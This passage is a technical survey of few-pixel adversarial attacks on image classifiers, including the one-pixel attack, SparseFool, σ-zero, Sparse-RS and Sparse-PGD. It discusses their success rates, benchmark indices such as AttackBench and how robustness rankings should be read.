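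The spread of the population sets the size of the steps. Early on, the candidates are far apart, so B − C is large and the challengers land all over the image. The steps shrink as the surviving candidates gather around a few promising pixels. Because each challenger is compared with only one existing candidate, a single good candidate cannot quickly displace the others, so the search is less likely to settle on a mediocre pixel.

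(The 2017 paper prints the formula with B + C, and so does its follow-up by Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018), *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*. This must be a slip. The follow-up describes the step in words as adding the scaled difference, and with a plus sign the challenger above would have a red value of 370.)

The search ends after 100 rounds, or sooner if the probability of the target class passes 50%. A full run needs about 40,000 queries to the classifier, but the averages for the three CIFAR-10 networks were between 12,400 and 20,000. For ImageNet, the researchers used an untargeted version that tries to lower the probability of the correct class and stops once it drops below 5%.

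The attack is black-box, but it requires the classifier's output probabilities because the winning label alone would not show which of two failed candidates came closer to changing that label.

### Moving along one axis

*One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* also describes the search geometrically. An image with n grey pixels is a point in a space with n axes, one for each pixel. Changing one pixel moves the point parallel to that pixel's axis. If the image had three pixels, a one-pixel attack could search three perpendicular lines that cross at the image, and a two-pixel attack could search the three planes that each contain two of those lines. In a colour image each pixel has three axes, so a one-pixel attack on a CIFAR-10 image could search 1,024 three-dimensional blocks instead of lines.

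An attack with a limit on L2 distance searches every direction within a small ball around the image. A one-pixel attack can change values all the way to the edge of the valid range, but only along the axes belonging to a single pixel. It succeeds if such a change crosses a boundary between two classes. An image can therefore lie very close to a boundary in a diagonal direction, where many pixels change slightly at once, even if no one-pixel change flips its label.

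### Success rates on the two test sets

The researchers attacked three convolutional networks, which process a picture by passing small filters across it. An all-convolutional network (AllConv), Network in Network (NiN) and VGG16 each labelled 85 to 88% of ordinary test images correctly. One experiment used 500 images from the CIFAR-10 test set on the machine-learning competition website Kaggle. The attack tried all nine wrong classes in turn for each image, and the image counted as flipped if any attempt succeeded. Another experiment used 500 images from the original test set and counted any wrong label as a success.

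| Network | Kaggle set, evolution | Kaggle set, random search | Original set, evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% |
| NiN | 72.85% | 41.72% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% |

(With 500 images, every rate should be a multiple of 0.2%. The Kaggle rates are not, so the number of images behind them was probably a little different.)

The gap between the two test sets is even wider for targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class. On the Kaggle images, 17 to 23% of these attacks succeeded, so an image could be pushed into about two of the nine wrong classes on average. On the original images, only 3.6 to 6.0% succeeded.

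Part of the explanation is that the Kaggle set, unlike ordinary CIFAR-10, contains altered images. Among its 300,000 images, the researchers saw duplicated, rotated, clipped and blurred pictures, and some with a few random bad pixels. Kaggle has not published how it made the changes. The researchers presented the alterations as an advantage because images in practice also contain unknown noise, but they are a drawback for measuring the count. If a photograph already has three bad pixels and the attack adds a fourth, the result does not show that the clean photograph has a count of 1.

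The Kaggle experiment also included misclassified images and treated the network's prediction as the true label. These images counted as flipped only if the attack changed that prediction, but they often lie near a decision boundary and so flip easily. Some successful attacks may even have changed a wrong prediction to the correct one. The experiment on the original set used only correctly classified images.

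Misclassified images alone cannot account for the gap, at least if the networks were about as accurate on the Kaggle images as on ordinary ones. If every misclassified image flipped and the others flipped at the rate seen on the original set, the totals would be about 33% for AllConv, 43% for NiN and 41% for VGG16, still far below the reported 64 to 73%. The alterations to the images probably explain much of the rest. The paper cites the networks' higher accuracy and confidence on the original set, which make the predicted labels there harder to change.

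For the original set, the researchers also modified two of the networks slightly and, at least for targeted attacks, cut the search to 300 candidates and 50 rounds. The attack succeeded least often against VGG16 on the Kaggle images and against AllConv on the original ones. The figures from the original set are the right ones for normal photographs that a network labels correctly. However, *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* still gives 68% as the attack's result on CIFAR-10, without mentioning the altered images.

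### ImageNet

The result for larger images comes from a much smaller test. The researchers attacked AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, using 150 images resized to 227 by 227 pixels, and reported a success rate of 16.04%, or about 24 images. With so few images, the true rate for similar ones could plausibly be between about 11 and 23%. AlexNet also classified only 57% of ImageNet images correctly, and the 150 test images presumably included some that it misclassified even before the attack, as in the Kaggle test.

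However, the search was less thorough. An image of this size has 51,529 pixels, about 50 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, but the researchers kept the population and the number of rounds the same. A full run of 40,000 queries could not try even one colour at every position. The lower success rate may therefore reflect an incomplete search as well as the smaller influence of one pixel in a larger image.

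The average confidence in the new label was 22.91%, compared with 65 to 79% on the Kaggle images. This is mostly because the search only tried to lower the probability of the correct class, and the lost probability could spread over 999 other classes.

### Evolution against luck

The researchers tested whether evolutionary search helps by comparing it with changing random pixels to random colours on the Kaggle images. Random search did worse on every network, by 19 percentage points on AllConv, 31 on NiN and 48 on VGG16. VGG16 would look about three times as robust as AllConv if judged by random search alone, but the two are close under evolutionary search.

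The researchers conclude from the random successes on AllConv and NiN that vulnerable pixels are quite common. How common they must be depends on the number of attempts, which the paper reports inconsistently. The researchers describe the random search as 100 attempts per image, but also state that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. If 100 attempts were enough to flip half the images, vulnerable pixels must be common, because even when 1% of all possible changes flip an image, 100 random attempts miss them all about 37% of the time. With 80,000 attempts, the search could succeed even if only one in tens of thousands of changes flips the image.

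Evolutionary search is not necessarily the most thorough method. The first stage of CornerSearch tries eight extreme colours at every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image. This takes 8,192 queries, fewer than the evolutionary search used on average, but it can still miss a pixel that flips the output only with an intermediate colour.

### Three pixels, five pixels and the easiest classes

Changing three pixels instead of one raised the share of Kaggle images whose AllConv label the attack could flip from 68.71% to 86.53%. The success rate of targeted attempts rose from about 20% to 41%. With five pixels, the targeted rate was 44.00%, and the attack could move many images into eight different wrong classes.

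The untargeted success rate was 86.34% with five pixels, slightly lower than with three. On the same network and images, the share of images that can be flipped cannot fall, since an attacker with five pixels can leave two of them unchanged. According to the paper's text, both tests used AllConv, but a caption lists NiN for the five-pixel test. If the network was the same, the search must have missed some successful attacks, which is plausible because it had to choose 25 numbers instead of 15.

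On the three CIFAR-10 networks, the attack changed its single pixel by an average of 123 to 145 levels out of 255 in each colour channel, so the pixel can be easy to see. In their 2018 follow-up, Su and colleagues spread the change over five pixels and made the search favour small changes. The average change fell to 15–23 levels, and the attack still flipped the classifier's output for 61–78% of images.

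Some pairs of classes flip much more easily than others. One pixel often turned cats into dogs and dogs into cats, but hardly ever turned cats into automobiles. Most pairs were about equally easy in both directions, but some were not. On the original test set, for example, ships often became airplanes, but airplanes seldom became ships. The researchers suggest that a class may have a long, thin region in the input space with most of its images near the edge, which would make it easy to push an image out of the region and hard to push one in. On the Kaggle images, the classes with this asymmetry differed from network to network, so the researchers doubted that an attacker could make much use of it.

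In the most extreme example, changing one pixel in a photograph of a dog made AllConv assign the image to any of the nine other classes, depending on the change, with nearly 100% confidence in each case.

### Why one pixel can be enough

The simplest explanation is that many images lie close to a boundary between classes, so a small change is enough to flip the output. The lower success rates on the original test set fit this, since the networks were more confident about those images. But being near a boundary does not explain why the dog image reached almost full confidence in nine different classes. For that image, at least, one pixel must have had an enormous influence on the scores.

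*One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* also questions an earlier explanation by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who argued that adversarial examples work because tiny changes to very many input values add up. The paper argues that changing many values may be unnecessary, since one pixel can be enough. But Goodfellow and colleagues were explaining small changes, and the one-pixel attack moves each of the pixel's colour values by about half its range, so both explanations can be true of the same network.

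Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, followed the effect of the changed pixel through a ResNet, a type of very deep convolutional network. Each layer of such a network produces a stack of grids called feature maps, one for each filter. Vargas and Su ran the network on the original and altered images and subtracted one set of feature maps from the other. For each layer, they kept the largest difference in the stack at each position, which produced a single picture they call a propagation map.

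In a successful attack, the difference began as a small spot and spread from layer to layer. By the last layer, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the map, and in places it was nearly as large as the highest value in the original feature maps. In another image, of a cat, Vargas and Su moved the pixel so that the attack failed, and the difference faded until it was almost invisible in the last layer.

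Two of the paper's other examples contradict the pattern this suggests, that an attack succeeds when its effect spreads and fails when the effect dies out. In a picture of a horse, the effect of one pixel spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack. The network's confidence fell from 99% to 52%, but the label stayed the same. In a picture of an airplane, the effect also spread widely, but the confidence fell only from 100% to 99%.

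Likewise, when Vargas and Su compared 318 successful attacks with 682 failures, the mean difference in each layer was very similar for both groups. However, the pixels changed in successful attacks tended to lie nearer the centre of the image, perhaps because the object is usually there.

Some spreading is expected because each unit takes input from a small patch of the layer below, so a single pixel can affect a larger area with every layer. The maps show how large the difference is and where it occurs, and therefore how one pixel can affect the whole network. They don't explain why the pixel flips one image and not another, because that depends on which class the difference favours, which the maps don't show.

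In a separate experiment, Vargas and Su tested how much the pixel's exact position matters. They took successful attacks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, made the same change at a different pixel, and checked whether the label still flipped.

| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, share of images flipped | 59% | 33% |
| Same change at a random pixel, share of successful attacks that still work | 4.9% | 3.1% |
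| Same change at one of the eight neighbouring pixels, share that still work | 33.1% | 31.3% |

Moving the change to a random place nearly always made the attack fail, but about a third of the successful attacks still worked after a move to a neighbouring pixel. That share was almost the same for both networks, although they differ greatly in design and overall vulnerability. Vargas and Su conclude that the weak spots are receptive fields, the patches of the image that feed a given unit, rather than single pixels. This is plausible for convolutional networks, which apply the same filter everywhere, so moving a pixel by one place largely moves its effect by one place. Still, about two-thirds of the attacks failed after the smallest possible move, so the exact pixel matters a good deal too.

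Vargas and Su also suggest that the altered pixel distracts the network from the parts of the image that identify the object, but they don't test this hypothesis.

### Reading a one-pixel success rate

The one-pixel success rate is the share of correctly classified images for which the attack found a single-pixel change that flips the classifier's output. The attack can miss such changes, so the true share of images that need only one changed pixel may be higher.

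The success rate gives one point on the robustness curve. If a network labels 88% of test images correctly and a one-pixel change flips 35% of those, its robust accuracy at a budget of one pixel is about 57%. The rate doesn't show how many pixels the remaining images need. Two networks can each have 30% of their images flipped by one pixel, while the rest need two pixels on one network and twenty on the other. The rate determines the median pixel count only when it exceeds one half, and the median is then 1. This is the case for all three networks on the altered Kaggle images, but the results on the original set do not establish a median of 1 for any of them.

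The success rate measures security against an unusual kind of attacker. Su and colleagues remark that an attacker who can change one pixel but not five is uncommon in practice, and that even a one-pixel attack requires access to every pixel, because the attacker must search the whole image for the right one. A high rate is good evidence that a classifier can depend heavily on a tiny part of its input, but a low rate is only weak evidence of safety, since changing three pixels may be enough where changing one is not.

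### One-pixel results on newer classifiers

Much of the later work has tried to make the search more efficient or more effective. *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (2023) introduced OPPSLA, which generates a small program to direct the search. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, it often needed about a tenth as many queries as earlier attacks, and the programs also worked on classifiers they had not been generated for. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, used one-pixel attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images to compare optimisation methods, including differential evolution, rather than to rank classifiers.

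There is no standard one-pixel success rate for current classifiers. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* covers 32 studies published up to February 2026, nearly all of which attacked older convolutional networks. It found virtually no standardised tests on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, or on the image-processing parts of models that handle both images and text. The review cautions against concluding that newer designs are more or less vulnerable. According to the review, the published success rates are also unsuitable for ranking attacks, because the studies used different images, networks and search settings.

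One piece of indirect evidence suggests that newer models still have this weakness. *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (2024) extended the Kyushu attack to four models trained on both images and text, and compared them with two strong image-only networks. Overall, the multimodal models were more vulnerable to changes in a few pixels. The paper's tentative explanation is that the two kinds of model are trained differently.

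Recent robustness tests tend to start with budgets above one pixel. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) tested CIFAR-10 classifiers with budgets of three or more pixels and found that a normally trained network has a robust accuracy of only about 6% when five pixels may change. Changing five or fewer pixels is therefore enough to make that network misclassify nearly all images, but the share that need exactly one changed pixel could be anywhere from a small minority to most of them.

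## Estimating the smallest count for every image

Unlike the one-pixel attack, which fixes the number of changed pixels at one, other attacks search each image for the smallest set of changes that flips the label, so one run over a test set estimates the whole robustness curve. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues combined several such attacks, kept the best result for each image and used the results to rank 30 classifiers trained to resist attacks. For few-pixel changes, they relied mainly on σ-zero.

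### SparseFool

*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) makes the search easier by minimising the total size of the changes instead of their number. The attack first finds a nearby point where the label flips, allowing small changes everywhere. It treats the boundary between the two classes as flat around that point, which makes the problem similar to the linear example in the first section. It then changes the input value with the most influence on the margin until the image reaches the flat boundary or the value hits its limit. If the value hits its limit first, the attack moves on to the next most influential value. If the image reaches the flat boundary and the label still has not flipped, the attack repeats the process from the altered image with a new boundary.

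A simpler version of the method ignored the limits on valid colours and fooled a VGG-16 network on almost every ImageNet image by changing 0.037% of the pixels. When Modas and colleagues clipped the altered images to valid colours, the success rate fell to 13%.

SparseFool changed a median of 0.14 to 0.29% of an ImageNet image's pixels, depending on the network, and took 5 to 10 seconds per image. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the medians were 1.07% and 1.27%, or 11 and 13 pixels. These are far above the minimum. Modas and colleagues ran the one-pixel attack on 100 images, adding pixels until it succeeded, and its medians on the same two networks were two pixels or fewer. It was much slower, at 100 seconds or more per image. SparseFool treats the decision boundary as flat, which is a good approximation only for images already close to the boundary.

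### The steps of σ-zero

σ-zero minimises a smooth approximation of the count itself. Each change δᵢ contributes

δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to the total, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91, a change of 0.01 adds 0.09, and an unchanged value adds nothing. The attack divides this total by the number of input values, then adds a loss that equals the margin plus 1 while the label is correct and zero once it is wrong.

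The attack starts from the original image and usually runs for 1,000 rounds. Each round has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the combined quantity and rescale it so that its largest entry is 1 or −1.
2. Move every value against the gradient, and clip the result to the valid range. The step size starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero over the run.
3. Undo every change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3.
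4. If the label is now wrong, raise the threshold by 0.01 times the step size. Otherwise, lower it by the same amount.
5. If the label is wrong and fewer values have changed than in any earlier success, save the image.

Suppose four grey pixels have values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the first step would change them by −1, −0.4, +0.2 and −0.05. The first pixel can only fall by 0.9, to 0. The threshold cancels the changes of 0.2 and 0.05, leaving two altered pixels. If the label has flipped, the attack records a count of 2 and raises the threshold to about 0.31.

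The loss is now zero, so only the approximate count still has a gradient, and it pulls the remaining changes back towards zero. The pull is about eleven times stronger on the change of 0.4 than on the change of 0.9. Later in the run, when the steps are small, such a pull brings the smaller change below the threshold, and the search sets it to zero. If the label then reverts to the correct one, the loss becomes positive again and the threshold starts to fall. The search therefore crosses the class boundary many times. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's removal attack, it can change a pixel again after restoring it.

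Cinà and colleagues tested the components by removing them. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, the full attack changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 channel values. Without the threshold, it changed more than 3,000, because the smooth approximation leaves tiny changes almost everywhere and each one counts as a changed value. Without the rescaled gradient, the median was 65. Adjusting the threshold made almost no difference as long as the gradient was rescaled, although Cinà and colleagues call every component essential. With a fixed threshold, the median was still 32 on this classifier, and on another it was 21 instead of 20. None of the tests removed the smooth approximation, so its contribution is unknown.

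The count treats tiny changes like large ones, so *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) instead measures how unevenly the change is spread. One of its measures is 0 when every value changes equally and 1 when only one value changes.

σ-zero's median count was 5 channel values on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and between 10 and 32 on nine networks trained to resist other kinds of attack. Its closest competitor starts from an image that already fools the network and works back towards the original. That attack's medians were 7 on the ordinary network and 13 to 34 on the others. On ImageNet it took about three to four minutes per image, compared with 1 to 6 seconds for σ-zero.

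On ImageNet, the median count was 5 for an undefended network and 0, 0, 3, 13 and 23 for five defended ones. An image that the classifier mislabels before any attack counts as 0, so a median of 0 means that it mislabelled at least half the test images. The defended network with a median of 3 labelled fewer images correctly before any attack than the undefended one (63% against 77%), so its lower median does not necessarily mean that it is easier to fool.

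The counts also depend on how long the search runs. Cutting the search from 1,000 rounds to 100 raised the median count for the undefended ImageNet network from 5 to 10.

### Channels, pixels and blocks

σ-zero counts channel values separately. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, let the user choose the unit. Their attack, ATOS, divides the input into groups, and each group contributes 1 − exp(−s / 2σ²), where s is the sum of the squared changes in the group. A group can be one channel value, one pixel with its three channels, or a square window that overlaps its neighbours. When σ is small, any noticeable change in a group contributes almost 1, so further changes in the same group add almost nothing. The attack starts with a large σ, which makes the total behave like a squared L2 distance, and then reduces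 it in stages until the total approximates the number of altered groups.

Heshmati and colleagues reported both pixels and channel values for untargeted attacks on a small CIFAR-10 network and a large ImageNet one.

| What ATOS minimises | CIFAR-10 pixels | CIFAR-10 channel values | ImageNet pixels | ImageNet channel values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel values | 10 | 14 | 131 | 141 |
| Pixels | 6 | 18 | 98 | 256 |

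Each version does better only in the unit it minimises. An attack that minimises channel values can therefore overstate the smallest number of pixels, even if it finds the fewest possible channel values. Keeping the changes together in blocks requires even more pixels, 15 on CIFAR-10 and 666 on ImageNet.

ATOS does not always find the smallest set. On a vision transformer, its pixel version changed 211 pixels, while the older PGD₀ needed only 170. Heshmati and colleagues did not compare ATOS with σ-zero.

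### The best result for each image

Published results for the same attack can differ greatly. Modas and colleagues reported that SparseFool fooled two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks on every image by changing about 1% of the pixels. When Cinà and colleagues ran it on another ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it succeeded on only 57% of images, and the median result changed all 3,072 values in the image.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions. Each could make up to 2,000 queries (forward or backward passes through the network) per image. Some differences in score came from the code. Two implementations of the same L1 attack scored about 91% and 26% on CIFAR-10 because the lower-scoring one used five random starts instead of one and ran out of queries.

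Scoring an attack requires something to compare it with, and the true minimum is unknown. *AttackBench* therefore uses the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found for each image. Scionis and colleagues call the result the attack frontier. They measure how close an attack comes to it with the Attack Optimality Index:

(R·K − area under the attack's curve) / (R·K − area under the frontier's curve).

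R is the classifier's ordinary accuracy, and K is the largest count on the frontier, the budget at which the frontier's curve reaches zero. Both areas stop at K. The index is 1 if the attack matches the frontier on every image, and 0 if it never succeeds with fewer than K changes.

For example, two attacks might find these counts for three correctly classified photographs:

| | Cat | Ship | Truck |
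|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Attack B | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Frontier | 3 | 4 | 8 |

Here K is 8, so the index depends on how far each count falls below 8. For attack A, the cat's count is 5 below and the other two images add nothing. For attack B, the cat's count is 3 below and the ship's is 4 below, which makes 7. The frontier's total is 5 + 4 = 9, so attack A scores 5/9, or 0.56, and attack B scores 7/9, or 0.78. Attack A found the smaller count on two of the three images, but it scores lower because it did so badly on the ship. An ensemble of both attacks scores 1.

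The truck does not affect either score. Attack B would still score 0.78 if it had needed 900 changes there instead of 9. One very resistant image can also inflate every attack's score. Suppose the frontier count is 20 for nearly every image but 300 for one of them. An attack that finds 25 instead of 20 on the typical images scores about (300 − 25) / (300 − 20), or 0.98, even though its counts on those images are 25% too high.

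In the L0 tests of *AttackBench*, σ-zero scored 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. The next best attack on CIFAR-10, with 85.3%, was Fast Minimum-Norm, which tightens its limit on the perturbation after each success and loosens it after each failure. PGD₀ scored only 66.7% on CIFAR-10 and 39.2% on ImageNet, partly because it chooses whole pixels and tends to change all three channels, while the benchmark counts every channel value.

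### Building an ensemble

No attack reached 100% in that benchmark, which suggests that combining attacks would give smaller counts. For the L0 distance, Scionis and colleagues used σ-zero, Fast Minimum-Norm and PDPGD, which replaces the count with a smoother function. They ran each method once in its normal form, five times from random starting points and nine times towards the most likely wrong classes. Each image therefore had 45 runs of up to 1,000 queries each.

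Running all 45 gives the frontier by definition, but it takes many queries. To build ensembles that need fewer, Scionis and colleagues started with no attacks and repeatedly added whichever run, or extension of a run, raised the average index most per extra query. They built ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries on 17 classifiers and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each classifier. σ-zero accounts for 80% of the queries in the smallest L0 ensemble and 71% in the largest.

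The L0 results count channel values, not pixels, because the study's definition applies to each input number separately. The study describes an earlier pixel-based test as restricted to grouped channels.

On the 13 test classifiers, the smallest ensemble's index ranged from 92.5 to 99.4%. The largest ensemble scored 98.1 to 99.5% on the CIFAR-10 classifiers and 99.3 to 99.8% on the ImageNet ones. Both ensembles scored lowest on a classifier trained against few-pixel attacks.

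### Ranking the defences

Scionis and colleagues compare classifiers against a defence frontier, the largest count that any classifier achieves on each image. A classifier's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its robustness curve divided by the area under the frontier's curve. These areas are mean counts, so the index is the classifier's mean count as a share of the frontier's.

Suppose the counts 3, 4 and 8 from the earlier example belong to classifier P, and the same attacks find 6, 2 and 4 for classifier Q. The defence frontier is then 6, 4 and 8, which adds up to 18. P scores 15/18, or 0.83, and Q scores 12/18, or 0.67.

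On CIFAR-10, the study ranked 20 classifiers with the 12,000-query ensemble. The table shows the top five for L0 and the top one for L-infinity, with ranks in brackets.

| Attacks used in training | L0 index | L-infinity index |
|---|---|---|
| Few-pixel attacks (TRADES method) | 72.2% (1) | 13.5% (18) |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks | 64.6% (2) | 45.6% (15) |
| L1 attacks | 63.4% (3) | 43.3% (16) |
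| Few-pixel attacks (PGD method) | 56.8% (4) | 10.3% (19) |
| L2 attacks | 50.1% (5) | 54.5% (12) |
| L-infinity attacks | 36.0% (13) | 87.7% (1) |

The classifier that best resists few-pixel changes ranks third from last against faint changes spread over the whole image, and 18th against changes measured by the L1 and L2 norms. A high minimum pixel count is therefore a poor guide to robustness in general.

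All ten ImageNet classifiers were trained against L-infinity attacks, but they fall into two groups for L0. Five have indices between 63.5% and 73.8%, and the other five between 8.9% and 21.3%. So the type of attack used in training does not determine the count by itself.

### Whole curves or single budgets

Because robustness curves can cross, Scionis and colleagues recomputed the rankings at ten budgets using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The rankings changed greatly on CIFAR-10 under L2, as mentioned in the first section, and all ten ImageNet classifiers moved at least two places under L-infinity. AutoAttack has no L0 version, so the study has no comparable figure for few-pixel changes.

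Under L0, which of two classifiers is more robust can depend on how many values may change. In σ-zero's results, two CIFAR-10 classifiers have robust accuracies of 25.4% and 23.5% when 24 channel values may change, but 2.5% and 4.6% when 50 may change. Both differences are small.

The number of places a classifier moves in the ranking when the budget changes can exaggerate how much the choice of budget matters. The ranking mostly reflects ordinary accuracy at a very small budget, and a handful of images can decide it at a very large one, because almost every image has flipped by then. Under L-infinity, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of classifiers whose curves crossed beyond the standard budget.

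Publishing the whole curve is clearly better than publishing one point, because the curve includes the result for every budget. The case for ranking by the area under the curve is weaker, because the area gives every additional change the same weight and, being a mean, is sensitive to a few images with very high counts. If a factory's owner knows that an attacker can reach at most five sensors, the height of the curve at five matters more than the area. Scionis and colleagues themselves advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose.

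Attacks designed for a single budget can also be stronger at that budget. The 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 test classifiers at the standard L-infinity budget, but on 10 when compared over the whole curve.

Comparing whole curves can reduce the number of queries needed to reject a weak classifier. Scionis and colleagues conclude that a new classifier can be discarded if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established one's after 12,000, because further queries can only lower the new curve. This is safe if 12,000 queries is the agreed test, but a stronger attack might later lower the established classifier's curve further.

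### Attacks missing from the pool

The attack frontier depends on the attacks used to produce it, so a new attack that finds smaller counts lowers the frontier and can change every index and ranking based on it. The L0 pool has only three methods, all of which use gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are unreliable for classifiers whose gradients are misleading or unavailable, and suggest adding black-box attacks.

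Some evidence suggests that the pool misses smaller counts. With a budget of 24 channel values, a black-box random search flipped 99.7% of images on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, slightly more than the 99.2% flipped by σ-zero, even though σ-zero could use the gradients.

A weak search can also favour some classifiers over others. With 4,000 queries, the classifier trained with the PGD method against few-pixel attacks ranked third on CIFAR-10, with an index of 60.3%. With 8,000 queries it fell to fourth, with an index of 57.0%, so the smaller ensemble had overestimated its robustness.

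An ensemble that scores 99.8% has almost matched the best results of its own pool, but those are still only upper bounds.

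## Testing classifiers against a fixed number of changed pixels

A tester can also fix the number of pixels in advance. The attack may then change any k pixels of an image to any valid colours, and the test measures the classifier's robust accuracy at that budget, which is one point on the robustness curve. This is easier than what σ-zero and CornerSearch do, because the attack can use the whole budget from the start and need not look for a smaller set of pixels once the label flips. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested 17 classifiers this way and introduced Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), an attack that draws on two older ones, one that ignores gradients and one that follows them at every step.

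### Random swaps

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a black-box attack that works by trial and error. The attack starts by picking k pixels at random and giving each a random extreme colour, with every channel either fully on or fully off. In each step it restores some of these pixels, changes the same number of new ones to random extreme colours, and runs the classifier on the result. It keeps the swap if the margin has fallen and otherwise returns to the previous image. Early steps swap many pixels and later steps only a few.

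A calculation in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows why such a crude search works. Suppose that an image has 1,024 pixels, that changing any of 50 helpful ones lowers the margin by the same amount, and that the label flips once ten of the 20 changed pixels are helpful. If the search starts with no helpful pixels and swaps one pixel at a time, the first improvement comes when it picks one of the 50 helpful pixels among the 1,004 unchanged ones, which happens about once in 20 steps. The last improvement is less likely because the swap must remove one of the 11 useless pixels and add one of the 41 remaining helpful ones. The probability of that is 11/20 × 41/1,004, or about one in 45. The expected waits for all ten improvements add up to about 300 steps. A search that kept every random swap would flip the label no more than about once in 70 million steps.

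With 50 pixels and 10,000 queries per image, Sparse-RS reduced the robust accuracy of two standard ImageNet classifiers to 1.8% and 4.2%. PGD₀ reduced it only to 13.0% and 18.8%, even though it could use the gradients. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS changed one network's output on every image it had classified correctly, and half of those images took 25 queries or fewer.

### Gradient steps on a mask

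*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) presents a white-box attack that splits the perturbation into a proposed colour change for every pixel and a mask that marks the k pixels where the change applies.

A mask consists of zeros and ones, so a gradient cannot adjust it by small amounts. The attack therefore gives every pixel a score and sets the mask to one at the k pixels with the highest scores. Each step moves the proposed colours by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the classifier's error, and adjusts the scores to favour pixels where the proposed change would raise the error more. If k is 2 and four pixels have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, the mask includes the first two. Raising the third score to 0.75 replaces the second pixel with the third. Small adjustments often leave the order unchanged, so if the mask stays the same for three steps and the classifier's output has not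 flipped, the attack draws new random scores.

Sparse PGD has a projected version, which updates the colours of only the pixels in the mask, and an unprojected version, which updates the colours of all pixels. In the unprojected version, a pixel that enters the mask later has already moved towards a damaging colour. Zhong and Liu combined both versions with Sparse-RS in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack. It runs each attack for up to 10,000 steps, counts an image as flipped if any attack succeeds, and runs later attacks only on the images that earlier ones failed to flip.

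Zhong and Liu ran the ensemble of attacks on the full CIFAR-10 test set with 20 pixels. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 0.0%. Four networks trained against L-infinity attacks kept between 5.3% and 6.7%, and four trained against L2 attacks kept between 4.9% and 14.1%. Under SparseFool alone, the L-infinity group's accuracy was 49 to 55%. Among networks with no few-pixel training, the two trained against L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all changes, did best at about 17%, although they were also less accurate before the attack.

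Sparse-RS, which does not use gradients, flipped the labels of more images than either version of sparse PGD on the L-infinity-trained networks, but fewer on the L1-trained and most of the L2-trained ones. Zhong and Liu attribute the first result to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients do not indicate which changes would flip its label. They suggest that few-pixel attacks are prone to it because cutting each step back to k pixels can take the search far from the direction of the gradient.

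### Why the gradient misjudges a whole pixel

Gradients can mispredict the effect of few-pixel attacks because they describe tiny changes, while these attacks make large ones. Suppose a grey pixel has a value of 0.2, and the margin falls at a rate of 0.5 as the pixel gets brighter. By linear extrapolation, turning the pixel white, a change of 0.8, would lower the margin by 0.4. But if the slope rises by 1.5 for each unit of brightness, it reaches zero when the pixel is at about 0.53, and further brightening raises the margin. By the time the pixel is white, the margin is 0.08 higher than at the start. Linear extrapolation is nearly right for a small change such as 0.03, where the predicted drop in the margin is 0.015 and the actual drop is about 0.014.

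*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* turns this into a general bound. If the slope can change by at most λ per unit of distance, then at distance t from the start it differs from its initial value by at most λt. Adding up these differences along the way gives

|actual change − forecast change| ≤ λ‖v‖² / 2,

where ‖v‖² is the sum of the squared changes in the pixel's channels. In the grey example this is 1.5 × 0.64 / 2 = 0.48, exactly the gap between −0.4 and +0.08. No channel can change by more than 1, so for a colour pixel the error can be as large as 1.5λ. If each channel may move by only 8 levels out of 255, as in a typical L-infinity test, the bound for one pixel is about a thousand times smaller. The forecast guarantees that a full pixel change lowers the margin only if the predicted fall is greater than 1.5λ.

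The paper measures the errors directly instead of estimating λ. The bound does not strictly apply at the kinks in ReLU networks. For each classifier, the researchers took 64 images whose classification had not flipped after about 1,000 search steps, then tried changing every remaining pixel, one at a time. The table shows the mean result for the 0.1% of pixels with the best forecasts, which is about 50 pixels on an ImageNet image and one on a CIFAR-10 image.

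| Classifier | Forecast change in margin | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-18, L-infinity-trained | −0.074 | +0.020 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, L-infinity-trained | −0.079 | +0.053 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, L-infinity-trained | −0.461 | −0.072 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, L2-trained | −0.564 | −0.110 |

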